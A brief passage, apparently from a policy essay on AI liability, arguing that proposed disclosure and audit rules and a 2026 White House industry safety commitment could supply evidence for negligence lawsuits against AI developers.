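Rules and lawsuits can also support each other. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a separate discussion draft that would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Those records would give victims much of the evidence that negligence claims now lack. AI executives also signed a safety commitment at the White House in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it lists layers of controls and audits that companies should adopt, and a victim could cite it in court as evidence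 of what the industry considers reasonable.
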